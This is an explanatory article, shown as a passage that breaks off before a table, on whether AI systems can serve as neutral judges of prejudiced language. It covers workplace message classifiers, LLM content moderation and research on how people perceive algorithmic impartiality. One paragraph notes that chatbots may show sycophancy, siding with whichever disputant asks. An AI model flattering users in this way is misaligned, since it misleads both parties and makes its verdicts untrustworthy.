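# Can an AI Be Trusted as a Neutral Judge of Prejudiced Language?

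## What an AI judge of biased language does, and what neutrality means

An AI judge of prejudiced language is a system that rates, labels or rules on whether speech or conduct is prejudiced, meaning that it demeans people or treats them worse because of a group they belong to. Social media companies use such systems to check posts, employers use them to check staff messages, and people who have fallen out with a friend or colleague ask chatbots who was in the wrong. A system can be impartial without the people affected seeing it that way, and they can also see it as impartial when it is not.

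### A reported remark

In a support team's group chat on Microsoft Teams, a workplace messaging program, one member writes, "The Nigerians on the late shift are all so aggressive." A Nigerian colleague reports the message as inappropriate.

The team is fictional, but the procedure comes from Microsoft's guide to Communication Compliance, its product for screening staff messages. The employee who reports the remark gets a confirmation that the others in the chat do not see. The message stays visible during the review. According to Microsoft's documentation of the product's policies, software copies the message to a queue and runs it through classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. If a classifier flags the message, its name and a severity value appear in the queue. A human reviewer, who may come from human resources, then decides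 whether to take the message down.

The hate classifier uses a scale from 0 to 7. Microsoft's guide to the scale, *Harm categories*, assigns level 3 to "prejudiced, judgmental, stereotypical characterization", and its sample sentence for that level is a complaint about an unnamed group, much like the complaint in the chat. Level 4 covers direct insults and slurs, and level 5 covers dehumanization. Customers can also choose a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which reports both levels 2 and 3 as 2. Level 2 on the full scale covers positive characterization or protection of a group, so a reviewer who saw only "Hate: 2" on the shorter scale could not tell whether someone had stereotyped Nigerians or defended them.

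### Scoring, ruling and mediating

The classifier in this case gives a text a category and a numerical score, and may do so without the context that gives the words their meaning. The 2024 version of Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on the service warns that it might be unable to analyze content in context, and recommends that customers use it to support human judgment rather than to automate the whole process.

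Ruling on a dispute takes more than scoring a sentence. An AI judge needs both employees' accounts to establish what happened on the late shift, whether the two have a history, and what the writer meant. It then has to decide who is at fault and who owes what to whom. It could correctly score the sentence in the chat as a stereotype and still rule wrongly, because the writer may have been repeating a customer's words to complain about the customer.

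An AI system acts as a mediator when it helps the two employees reach their own agreement without giving a verdict. It might restate each employee's grievance in terms the other can answer, or draft an apology that both will accept. It can still favour one employee by pressing the other harder to give way, and this would not show up in any score.

Scoring happens on the largest scale in content moderation, the policing of posts on online platforms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI does half of its content review and that the share would grow by the end of the year, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The newer tools run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce and interpret language, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*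 (2026). When Meta (2026) announced the change, it mostly named scams and illegal content as violations, not hate speech. It said people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals by users whose accounts it has disabled. Some Meta staff told the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, according to Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

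Communication Compliance is an example from the workplace. A related use is giving professionals feedback on their own conduct, which often means judging how they behave in a conversation rather than a particular sentence. Dirks, Beneteau and colleagues (2022), in *Battling Bias in Primary Care Encounters*, asked 21 clinicians what kind of tool might help them notice bias in how they talk to patients. One clinician imagined a device that would report, after a visit, "You interrupted the patient after they had been speaking for one minute." Such a device would count interruptions, but the clinician would still have to decide whether they showed prejudice.

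People use general chatbots such as ChatGPT more informally, pasting in an exchange of messages or describing a dispute from memory and asking who was wrong. They may then use the answer in a workplace complaint. In *Stay Neutral with AI-Drafted Workplace Allegations*, workplace investigator Reddick (2026) describes receiving a multipage, tightly organized complaint "peppered with legal terminology". Either the Nigerian employee or the writer of the remark could bring a document like that to human resources.

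### How the systems reach a verdict

Some AI judges are classifiers that learn from human labels. People mark thousands of messages as hateful or not, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match those marks as closely as possible. The program then gives each new message a score, often between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a cut-off above which a message counts as hateful. *Classification is a RAG problem*, a 2025 paper on hate speech detection, used a cut-off of 0.5 for several widely used moderation tools, including Google's Perspective API.

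OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier of this sort "never actually sees the safety policy". The labellers had a policy, but the program has only their labels and must infer the rule from what the flagged messages have in common. Its results therefore depend on which messages people select, who labels them, what instructions the labellers follow, and where people set the cut-off. Microsoft's *Learn about trainable classifiers* explains that customers who build their own classifier start with one set of examples that definitely belong to the category and another set that definitely do not, which leaves out the doubtful remarks that colleagues are most likely to disagree about.

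The cut-off alone can decide whether the chat remark about the late shift is flagged. With the same rating, the remark appears flagged in the queue if the employer asks for alerts from level 2 upwards, but passes if the employer asks for them only from level 4. Microsoft encourages customers to choose their own cut-off, and gives the example of a children's game, which might flag milder content than a game for adults.

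**Language models with a written policy.** Here the operator writes the rule down and hands it to the model together with the message. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, sets the procedure out formally. The operator joins an instruction *I*, a policy *P* and the content *C* into a single input *q*. From this the model, with its learned parameters *θ*, yields the probability

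*p* = *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* = 1 | *q*),

where *y* = 1 stands for a violation of the policy. The system flags the message if *p* passes a threshold *τ*, which the operator sets. ShieldGemma, a moderation model that *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines, obtains its probability by comparing how likely the model is to answer "Yes" and how likely to answer "No" when the question is whether the content breaks the policy. If "Yes" is three times as likely as "No", *p* is 0.75, and the message fails at ShieldGemma's threshold of 0.5. ShieldGemma gives no reasons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which appeared in October 2025, writes out its reasoning along with its conclusion.

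The largest choice people make is the policy. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) contains two hate speech policies for a model to apply. The permissive one removes content "only when it explicitly dehumanizes people" because of a characteristic such as race or religion, and leaves up content that is only crude or offensive. The restrictive one removes anything that someone could consider disrespectful toward any person or group, whatever the intent, and includes the instruction "When in doubt, remove." A model that followed its instructions would leave up the remark about the Nigerians under the permissive policy and remove it under the restrictive one. A third policy, in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), sorts posts into hate speech, offensive speech and normal speech. Its hate speech category includes anything that demeans people because of traits such as nationality, so the remark would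 probably be labeled hate speech, which is a more serious judgment than "remove" alone.

Even a clear policy leaves gaps, so the same paper supplements its official text with a learned "playbook" of interpretation for cases such as counter-speech, in which people condemn bigotry. Training also brings human labels back in, since OpenAI trained the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. The company acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than a model reasoning from the policy, and that the reasoning is slow and expensive to run. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model examines, which means that a remark they miss is never checked against the written policy.

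Some designs mix the two methods. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) has a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about a text, beginning with whether it targets someone for a protected characteristic and whether it is derogatory or hostile. A decision tree, a short chain of if-then steps that a person can read, turns the answers into a verdict. The tree learns its steps from labelled examples, so human labels determine how much each answer counts. With this design, the writer of the text could see which answers led to the verdict and dispute one of them.

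**General chatbots asked for an opinion.** A chatbot has no policy for the case unless the user supplies one. The standard it applies comes from its training text and its developer's decisions about how it should answer, and the user cannot read that standard as they could a policy. The standard may also vary between products. Girón and colleagues cite earlier work in which different language models often disagreed markedly about the same content.

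The person asking also chooses how to describe what happened. The Nigerian employee might write, "My coworker said we are all aggressive. Was that racist?" The coworker might write, "I said the late shift was being aggressive and now someone has reported me. Isn't that an overreaction?" Both descriptions are partly true, but the second leaves out the word that matters most. A chatbot given only one account cannot recover what that account omits. It may also show sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to side with or flatter the user, and so could give each employee a favourable verdict.

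### Four senses of neutrality

A neutral judge may mean one with no stake in the outcome. In that sense, the hate classifier is more neutral than a manager who is friends with the writer. But the organisations around it do have interests. The employer pays for the software, and its administrators choose which classifiers to run, as Microsoft explains in its overview of the product. An employer may want to avoid disputes in the office, or to have a record of having acted on complaints.

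Even application is a different property, which means giving the same verdict to cases that differ only in who the people are. Communication Compliance also offers a classifier for discrimination, which Microsoft describes as sensitive to discriminatory language against Black communities "when compared to other communities". Microsoft doesn't say how large the difference is. If it is real, the remark about Nigerians could trigger an alert while the same remark about the Poles on the late shift went through. The software would then be applying its rule unevenly, even though it had nothing to gain from either result. A swap test, which gives a judge two versions of a case with only someone's identity changed, is designed to catch this. To reduce bias among human reviewers, Microsoft replaces the names of sender and recipient with pseudonyms, which conceals who wrote the remark but not whom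 it is about.

A judge can also apply a rule evenly even though one of the parties rejects it. If the employer adopted the restrictive policy and enforced it equally for remarks about every nationality, the writer could still object that it punishes clumsiness along with prejudice. Under the permissive policy, the Nigerian colleague would object that it leaves a plain stereotype standing. Neither could settle the matter by appealing to an agreed definition of hate speech, because, as Girón and colleagues observe, laws, platforms and scholars define it differently. Meta's answer to its critics has the same problem. Dupré reports that the company said it holds all its users to one set of rules and that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers. The first claim is about even application and the second is about errors in enforcing Meta's own rules, so neither gives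 a user who thinks those rules are wrong a reason to be reassured.

Agreement on the standard doesn't guarantee a neutral judgment. Both employees may have signed a code of conduct that forbids ethnic stereotypes, and both may think the code is good. The manager who drinks with the employee who wrote the remark can still call it a joke and dismiss the complaint.

Finally, perceived neutrality is the belief that a judge has no stake or favourite, whether or not that is true. Both employees might accept "Hate, level 3" because a machine produced it, even if the same machine would have let the remark about Poles through. They might also reject a rating from a system that treats every group alike, the writer because the employer chose the software, and the colleague because no program has had to work a shift after hearing that sentence. Their trust would be justified only if it matched how the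 system had been shown to perform on stereotypes about a nationality that contain no slur, so a good record on slurs would not be enough.

### How people respond to a machine's verdict

Psychologists call one of the habits behind these reactions the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are objective, consistent and unemotional. Someone who relies on it believes the rating is fair before learning anything about the labels, policy or cut-off behind it.

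Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. A reviewer shows it by accepting a classifier's "level 3" rating after second-guessing the same rating from a junior colleague. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm does as well or better. One person can show both, trusting software to find slurs but insisting on a human for a remark whose meaning depends on tone or history.

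Procedural justice is how fair people think the process behind a decision was, apart from its outcome. When a reviewer removes the message from the chat, the writer receives a notice with the original text and can look up the policy condition that applied. Having this reason may make the process seem fairer, even to a writer who dislikes the result. A chance to explain the message before the decision may also help. Whether the writer gets one depends on the employer's reviewers, because the classifier has no way to collect an explanation.

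## The view that AI is more impartial than people

People who favour an AI judge point to the things that can sway a human reviewer. A human resources reviewer who opens the report about the Nigerians on the late shift may know both employees, and one of them may be a friend. The reviewer may also be tired, or worry about how senior managers will react to a finding of prejudice. A program belongs to no ethnic group, has no career that a finding could damage, and does not get irritable late in the day. It can also apply one rule to every message in the company, whereas two managers in different offices may judge the same sentence differently and never find out.

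*Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) describes a version of this argument that the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu made in 2018. They argued that AI could serve as an "artificial moral advisor" that would judge consistently by a person's own principles, without human prejudice. The advisor would hold people to standards they already accept, such as a code of conduct that both employees have signed, so it would not need to settle what morality requires.

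Evidence of human bias strengthens the case. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, cites a 2004 experiment in which employers responded 50% more often to résumés with a white name than to equivalent résumés with a Black name. The paper also cites the argument that bias is easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person. It is probably easier to find, too. An employer can run a classifier on the same remark about ten nationalities and compare the scores, but a manager given those ten remarks would guess the purpose and answer accordingly.

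Even without a motive to discriminate, an algorithm can treat people unevenly. It can pick up bias by copying past human decisions, as Bigman and colleagues explain, or by learning from data that a biased workplace produced. A hiring program might mark women down because women left the company sooner, even though sexism drove them out. A hate speech classifier could pick up its labellers' habits in the same way, and only audits of its verdicts can show whether it has. Most of the research on this view instead examines whether people believe that machines are impartial and how they act if they do.

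### Rated impartial, but seldom chosen

Claudy and colleagues asked 118 people to imagine that they had applied for jobs at two companies. At one, an experienced human resources manager would use personal judgment to decide whether to hire them. At the other, an AI program would decide using large amounts of data. Participants moved a slider to show which procedure they thought more impartial, from -10 for the manager to +10 for the AI. On average, they rated the AI more impartial, with a score of 4.18, but 76.7% wanted the manager to decide.

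The participants' written reasons help explain the gap. Of those who chose the AI, 93% did so because they thought it was less biased. People who chose the manager often gave the opposite kind of reason, such as "The machine doesn't take into account my charm." On a second slider, participants on average rated their own chance of getting the job higher if the manager decided (-2.68 on the same scale). At least some of them seem to have believed that the AI really was impartial and that this would put them at a disadvantage.

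In their next experiment, Claudy and colleagues varied which way the human was biased. They asked 369 people to consider four decisions, about a job, a layoff, a university place and a loan, and to choose between a human official who preferred people with certain demographic characteristics and an AI program that ignored them. Of the participants told that they had the preferred characteristics, 63% chose the official, compared with 19% of those told that they lacked them. Of those told that the official was biased but not in which direction, 63% chose the AI.

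The wording of the scenarios limits what these figures can show. Participants read that the program had "no preferences for demographic characteristics". Their choices therefore show how much people want an impartial judge when they are told one is available, but reveal little about whether they would consider a real AI system impartial. The experiment also did not offer an unbiased official. Participants who chose the AI when they did not know the direction of the official's bias were avoiding a person they knew to be biased, so their choice is a weaker endorsement of AI than it first appears.

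The final experiment no longer told participants that the AI was impartial. Its 318 participants imagined being retail managers who had applied for a job at a large department store. Some imagined that they had made their career at a prestigious shop and were respected throughout the industry. Others imagined that they worked at an insignificant shop and that people in the industry looked down on them. All chose whether the store's current manager or "a highly sophisticated" AI would interview them and make the hiring decision. Only 19.3% of the respected applicants chose the AI, compared with 41.4% of those with low status. The low-status applicants also rated impartiality as slightly more important to their choice (4.03 against 3.74 on a five-point scale).

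Claudy and colleagues say their results show that the usual preference for human judges reverses once people have human bias in mind. It did reverse in the experiment with openly biased officials. In the department store experiment, interest in the AI doubled among the applicants with the most to fear from a human interviewer, but nearly six in ten of them still chose the human manager.

If people in a dispute over a remark behave in the same way, their choice of judge will depend on how they expect a human to treat them. A writer who drinks with the manager would ask for the manager, and the Nigerian colleague, who knows they are friends, would be more likely to ask for the AI. They could make these opposite requests even if they agreed about which judge is more impartial. An employee's request for an AI judge may therefore be better evidence about the company's managers than about the software.

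Claudy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in these experiments stood to gain or lose a real job, and they recommend offering employees the choice when actual promotions or bonuses are at stake. They also did not ask participants what they thought of the people who set up the AI. An employee who distrusts the employer may also distrust the software.

### When an algorithm discriminates

Claudy and colleagues measured impartiality in general, while Jago and Laurin (2022), in *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination*, tested the more specific belief that algorithms discriminate less than people do. Across seven studies, they found that people tend to believe this because they see algorithms as more accurate and less emotional evaluators. People were also more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they thought they might face discrimination. Jago and Laurin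 call the resulting comfort with algorithms "potentially erroneous", since an algorithm can make discrimination both systematic and harder to see.

That danger is clearest when an algorithm has already produced unequal results. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) compared how people react to gender or racial disparities produced by an algorithm and by a human. People were less likely to see bias in the algorithm's decisions. They believed that an algorithm applies its rules without regard to who someone is, and so treats everyone equally. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that this belief made people less willing to act against a possibly discriminatory outcome and more inclined to endorse stereotypes. Someone who is sure that the procedure was fair, and who sees one group do worse under it, may conclude that something is wrong with the group.

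The same reasoning could mislead people about an AI judge of language. Suppose a company's software flags messages by its Nigerian staff far more often than messages by anyone else. If colleagues assume that the software is impartial, they may take the flags as evidence that Nigerians write offensive messages more often. They would suspect prejudice if a manager had flagged the same messages.

Bigman and colleagues measured how large this difference in suspicion is. Their participants read about a fictional technology company, AeonTech, that hired almost no women. An audit had traced the problem to the first stage of screening, where either a human resources specialist or an algorithm systematically gave women fewer stars than men. In the first study, with 230 people after exclusions, participants rated the screener on scales from 0 to 100:

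| What participants rated | Algorithm | Human specialist |
|---|---|---|
| How far it discriminated | 80 | 89 |
| How far prejudice motivated it | 54 | 72 |
| How objective it was | 51 | 25 |

After reading that a screening algorithm had marked women down, participants mostly recognized that it had discriminated, but still rated it twice as objective as a person who had done the same thing.

A second study, of 770 people, measured moral outrage, meaning anger and disgust at the discrimination. Outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the human. Participants saw the algorithm as less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the whole difference. Bigman and colleagues also found that knowledge of AI did not remove this difference. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI than the average Norwegian showed a larger gap,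 while those who knew least showed none.

Participants' outrage did depend on what they read about the programmers. When the algorithm's developer was a company known for its hostility to women, outrage was about the same as for a human (5.83 and 5.85 on a seven-point scale). When the developer was a company run by women that paid both sexes equally, outrage fell to 4.96. The algorithm discriminated in the same way in every version. People could therefore excuse a product's bias more readily when its developer has a good reputation, although that reputation is not evidence of how the product performs.

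People may reasonably feel less outrage at a program and blame it less if it has no motive, since prejudice is partly a matter of motive. Bigman and colleagues do not call this reaction a mistake. But the women AeonTech turned away lost the same jobs whether a program or a person rejected them, and the leniency can extend to the employer. In one study, 225 men considered a lawsuit for intentional discrimination. They rated the company's liability at 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had screened applicants and at 67 when a person had.

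Using an algorithm does not always protect a company from anger. In another study, before participants had heard of any discrimination, they were angrier with AeonTech for using an algorithm than for using a human (24 against 11 out of 100). After they heard of it, they were about equally angry with the company whether a human or an algorithm was responsible. A company that uses an AI judge might therefore begin with less goodwill, even if people later excuse the AI.

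One paper, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), contradicts the general pattern. In its four studies, with 1,252 participants in total, people saw more sexist motivation in an algorithm than in a human who had taken the same discriminatory action. Bigman worked on both projects, so a disagreement between rival laboratories cannot explain the conflict. Most of the research supports the view that algorithms attract less suspicion, but the effect may depend on details of the scenario that no one has yet identified.

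### What the public expects

Recent surveys suggest that most Americans do not trust AI to be unbiased. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens between March 31 and April 2 how much they trusted AI to make unbiased decisions. Eight percent answered "a great deal" and 24% "a fair amount", while 27% answered "not much" and 29% "not at all". Fewer trusted it to make ethical decisions, with 23% answering "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

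The YouGov question does not mention human judges, and someone who distrusts AI may distrust people more. Pew Research Center asked respondents to compare AI with humans in an older survey of 11,004 US adults, conducted in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* reports that 47% said AI would do better than humans at treating all job applicants the same way, and 15% said it would do worse. Respondents were much less hopeful about tasks that call for insight into a person. For example, 17% thought AI would be better at seeing potential in applicants who did not perfectly fit the job description, and 44% thought it would be worse.

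A few months later, in the summer of 2023, a poll by ASA (2023), the trade association for American staffing companies, seemed to find the opposite. The association asked employed adults whether AI screening tools were more or less prone to bias than human recruiters, and 34% answered "more" while 16% answered "less". Among job seekers, 49% thought the tools were more biased. The two polls sampled different populations, but their wording may matter more. Pew asked about treating everyone the same, and ASA asked about bias. A respondent could consistently believe that a program applies the same rule to every applicant and that the rule favours some of them. The surveys do not show whether opinion has changed since 2022, because no question was used in more than one of them.

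People's answers also depend on what they compare AI with. Reminding people that human decisions can be biased makes the use of AI seem less problematic, according to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*. But in the experiments in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, participants saw more bias in decisions they attributed to an algorithm than in those they attributed to themselves, and they were more willing to correct the algorithm's. The person who wrote the chat remark might therefore think an AI judge fairer than the manager but less fair than their own view of what happened.

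People can believe that AI treats everyone equally and still not want it to decide. In Pew Research Center's survey, 71% opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision and 7% were in favour. Opinion is much the same now, although far more people use AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026. Nearly three-quarters had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. For each decision, between 45% and 54% said AI should have no part.

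Few people gave bias as a reason for this reluctance in a 2022 Pew Research Center survey. Two-thirds of respondents would not have wanted to apply to an employer that used AI in hiring decisions. When asked why, 44% of them said that AI would miss the human side of an applicant or that they preferred dealing with a person, and only 3% specifically mentioned design flaws that could lead to bias or discrimination. Among the 32% who would have been willing to apply, the most common reason was that AI could be objective or fair. These answers fit Claudy and colleagues' first experiment, in which most people thought the AI was more impartial but still wanted the manager.

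### Groups that face discrimination

People who expect prejudice from human judges have the most to gain from an impartial machine, so the findings of Jago and Laurin, and of Claudy and colleagues, suggest that Black Americans would be more enthusiastic about AI than white Americans. The Pew survey results are mixed. Black adults were far more likely than white adults to call racial bias in hiring a major problem (64% against 30%), and somewhat less likely to rule out applying to an employer that used AI in its decisions. But Black and Hispanic adults were also less likely than white or Asian adults to believe that AI would be better than humans at treating applicants alike.

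The news outlet Capital B reported that, among respondents who saw racial bias in hiring as a problem, 47% of Black people thought AI could improve matters, compared with 54% of white and Hispanic people and 64% of Asian Americans. One in five Black respondents expected AI to make the problem worse, the highest share of any group, though more than twice as many expected an improvement. Black Americans appear more sceptical than white Americans of both human recruiters and AI, and their distrust of recruiters does not automatically lead them to trust software.

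Experimental results are also mixed. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that members of stigmatized groups, like everyone else, were slower to see bias in an algorithm's decisions than in a person's. In a large British sample, Bigman and colleagues found that men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did. Among women, the difference was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is only a hint that the targets of discrimination are less forgiving of algorithms.

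Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, offer an explanation that could reconcile some of these results. They used one existing dataset and four experiments to study how racial minorities, women and older adults respond to a business whose algorithm discriminates against their own group. People responded more negatively when the algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as a human would. It gave this impression when it had learned from data that did not represent their group properly, or when it used a proxy, such as postal code for race. On this account, members of these groups give an algorithm the benefit of the doubt while they think it only calculates, and stop when they learn that it sorts people as a human would.

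Groups also disagree about what a fair algorithm would do. Some researchers distinguish even-handed algorithms, which treat groups alike, from "affirmative" ones, which favour historically disadvantaged groups. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that people of every political leaning, race and gender approved of even-handed algorithms and condemned discriminatory ones, which favoured privileged groups. In hiring, liberals rated affirmative algorithms as highly as even-handed ones, while conservatives thought them as unfair as discriminatory ones. An AI judge that treated slurs against minorities more severely than slurs against majorities might divide liberals and conservatives in the same way, and both sides might believe they were asking for impartiality.

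### From hiring to speech

Nearly all of this research concerns the allocation of jobs, loans, university places and the like. In those settings, many people think an impartial judge ignores group membership. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) reports that people rated hiring algorithms as fairer when these were described as blind to applicants' age, gender and race than when the description mentioned no approach to fairness. A judge of prejudiced language cannot be blind in this way, because it has to know whom a remark is about. If the nationality were removed from the message in the group chat, the judge would see only a complaint about the late shift.

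The belief that algorithms apply rules without regard to individuals may also make people less willing to let them judge prejudiced language. It reassures a loan applicant who fears that the bank's manager dislikes foreigners, but it would worry an employee who had quoted a customer's insult to complain about it and needs a judge to distinguish quoting an insult from using one. The hiring studies are therefore good evidence that people think machines are unprejudiced, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a machine's ruling on what someone meant.

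Research on personal advice comes somewhat closer to a dispute between colleagues. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes an experiment in which Howe and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's answers to 50 dilemmas from newspaper advice columns next to the columnists' own answers. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, more empathetic and better overall, but still said they would rather consult a human about their own problems. This resembles the pattern in Claudy and colleagues' first experiment, although an advice columnist reads only one person's account and does not have to decide between two.

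Experiments with AI mediators involve several parties. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had small groups in the United Kingdom discuss divisive political issues. A language model drafted a statement of the group's shared position from the members' written opinions, then revised it after they criticized it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators more often than not, which suggests that people can accept a machine as a third party when it helps them put an agreement into words. The model did not decide who was right or find anyone prejudiced.

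## The view that judging prejudice needs a person

People who want a human to decide these cases can accept that a program has no personal ties to the people involved, but they doubt that impartiality is enough. To decide whether a remark was prejudiced, a judge has to work out what the speaker meant and how the listener could reasonably take it, then give both of them an answer they can argue with. On this view, a machine is bad at interpreting the remark and has no standing to give that answer.

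### What a person is supposed to add

The wording of a remark often does little to show whether it is prejudiced. If a manager greets a colleague with "Here comes trouble," the greeting may be an old joke between them. It may also be the fourth such greeting to the only Black member of the team, who has already asked the manager to stop. Telling these cases apart requires knowing more than the three words, such as the history between the two people and the tone. Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) write in *Common sense or censorship* that swearing is explicit, so software can filter it without knowing the context. Hate speech, they say, can be implicit, and recognizing it takes "a more nuanced reading" as well as empathy for the group under attack.

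A human investigator can also gather missing information by talking to both colleagues and anyone else who was present. That advantage may not last, since an employer could let a language model read the earlier messages and question both sides. An older argument for the view is that machines cannot follow language. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites a 2017 experiment in which ungrammatical distracting text cut the reading accuracy of some programs from over 75% to 7%. Today's language models read far better than those programs did, so the result is now weak evidence for the view.

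A more durable argument concerns what a judge owes the accused. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whom Chen and colleagues quote, held that adjudication lets the affected party participate by "presenting proofs and reasoned arguments" for a favourable decision. He thought that anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys adjudication itself. If a machine cannot respond to reasons, the accused employee's explanation is only more text for it to process. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that legal procedures show respect by treating people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. This matters a great deal when the charge is prejudice, because such a finding is partly about someone's character.

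Research on procedural justice gives the argument some support. Chen and colleagues review studies in which people rated a procedure as fairer when they could speak, even if what they said had little influence on the decision. The chance to speak acknowledges them as members of the community, but only if they feel that someone has heard them and that the hearing is not a sham. People who lose a case also tend to want reasons, and accept them more readily when they seem sincere and specific.

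Finally, a human judge can be held accountable for the verdict. An employee can ask a manager to defend a finding, complain to the manager's boss, and expect an apology if the finding was wrong. Supporters of human judges think managers take care because their reputation is at stake, although supporters of AI judges see this as a source of bias. An AI system can give reasons for its verdict, but it faces no consequences if the verdict is wrong. The employer can take responsibility for the software, but then a person has to defend the software's judgment instead of their own.

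Many human procedures don't meet this standard either. A contractor who deletes a post after a glance hasn't heard from anybody and will never meet the person who wrote it. Chen and colleagues quote the law professor Eugene Volokh, who says the question is whether AI judges "are at least as fair as human judges", not whether they are perfectly fair. The case for a human judge is therefore much stronger in a workplace investigation, where somebody interviews both employees, than in the review of flagged posts.

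### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the idea of algorithm aversion in 2015. In most of their experiments, the task was to predict how well business students had done from their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts and learned how accurate they were. Others watched a human's forecasts, or both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's. The model was more accurate, but people who had watched it forecast, and had seen its mistakes, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat the human. *Human aversion?* (2025) summarizes the result as people heavily penalizing algorithms for errors that they forgive in humans.

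People will see some of the mistakes an AI judge of language makes. If it flags an employee who was only quoting an insult, coworkers will probably hear about it. Dietvorst and colleagues' findings suggest that they would lose more trust in the system than in a manager who had made the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in 2019. They asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them identical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that people often have more confidence in algorithmic advice despite knowing little or nothing about how the algorithm works.

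The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues let participants see the algorithm fail and Logg and colleagues did not. Both teams used tasks with correct answers that they could look up. Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that aversion to algorithms is greater for subjective tasks that seem to require human insight, according to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026). Deciding what a colleague meant by a joke seems to be such a task.

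Newman and colleagues (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, studied personnel decisions, which are closer to a workplace complaint. They accepted that an algorithm might remove human bias from these decisions, and asked whether the employees it evaluated would think it fair. In laboratory experiments and a large experiment inside an organisation, people considered the same decision less fair when an algorithm had made it than when a person had. They thought the algorithm was reductive because it left out context and qualities that are hard to put into numbers. Someone can therefore believe that a machine is unbiased and still feel that it has judged a simplified version of them. This may be why most of Claudy and colleagues' job applicants wanted the manager to decide.

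Qin and colleagues tried to reconcile the two literatures in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis that pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not require personal treatment. On average, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held and favoured humans by 0.50 otherwise.

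MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task for which people tend to favour AI, and therapy and job interviews as examples where they resist it. Co-author Jackson Lu attributes the resistance to people seeing themselves as unique and doubting that AI can grasp their personal situation. On this account, people should be fairly comfortable with software that searches millions of posts for slurs, but much less so with software that rules on what they said to a colleague.

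The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports that 13 people rated how much emotion each of 93 kinds of decision involved. When the researchers used these ratings in place of the need for personal treatment, the ratings did not help predict where people would prefer AI. People seem to care more about whether a judge will treat them as individuals than about whether the subject is emotional.

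But the prediction about judges of prejudiced language is an extrapolation, because the same supplement's list of included articles has nothing published after 2022 and no experiments on removing hate speech. The results also vary widely. Even when both conditions for preferring AI are met, the researchers' 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from a slight preference for humans (−0.14) to a clear preference for AI (0.67).

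### A hearing before an AI judge

Chen and colleagues tested directly whether people think a machine can give someone a fair hearing. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people, representative of the US population, and had each read a story about a 25-year-old called John Smith. The decision goes against him in every version. In one, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens. In another, he asks for bail after the police find marijuana in his car. In the third, a judge is sentencing him for manslaughter, because a bank teller had a fatal heart attack when he waved a gun at her during a robbery.

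The stories varied in three other ways. The decision came from either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. At a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm could then assess his "credibility and emotions". The decision was also either interpretable or not. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. When it was not interpretable, participants read that the reasoning was rigorous but too complex to describe simply.

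Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. The table shows how much each feature changed the average rating.

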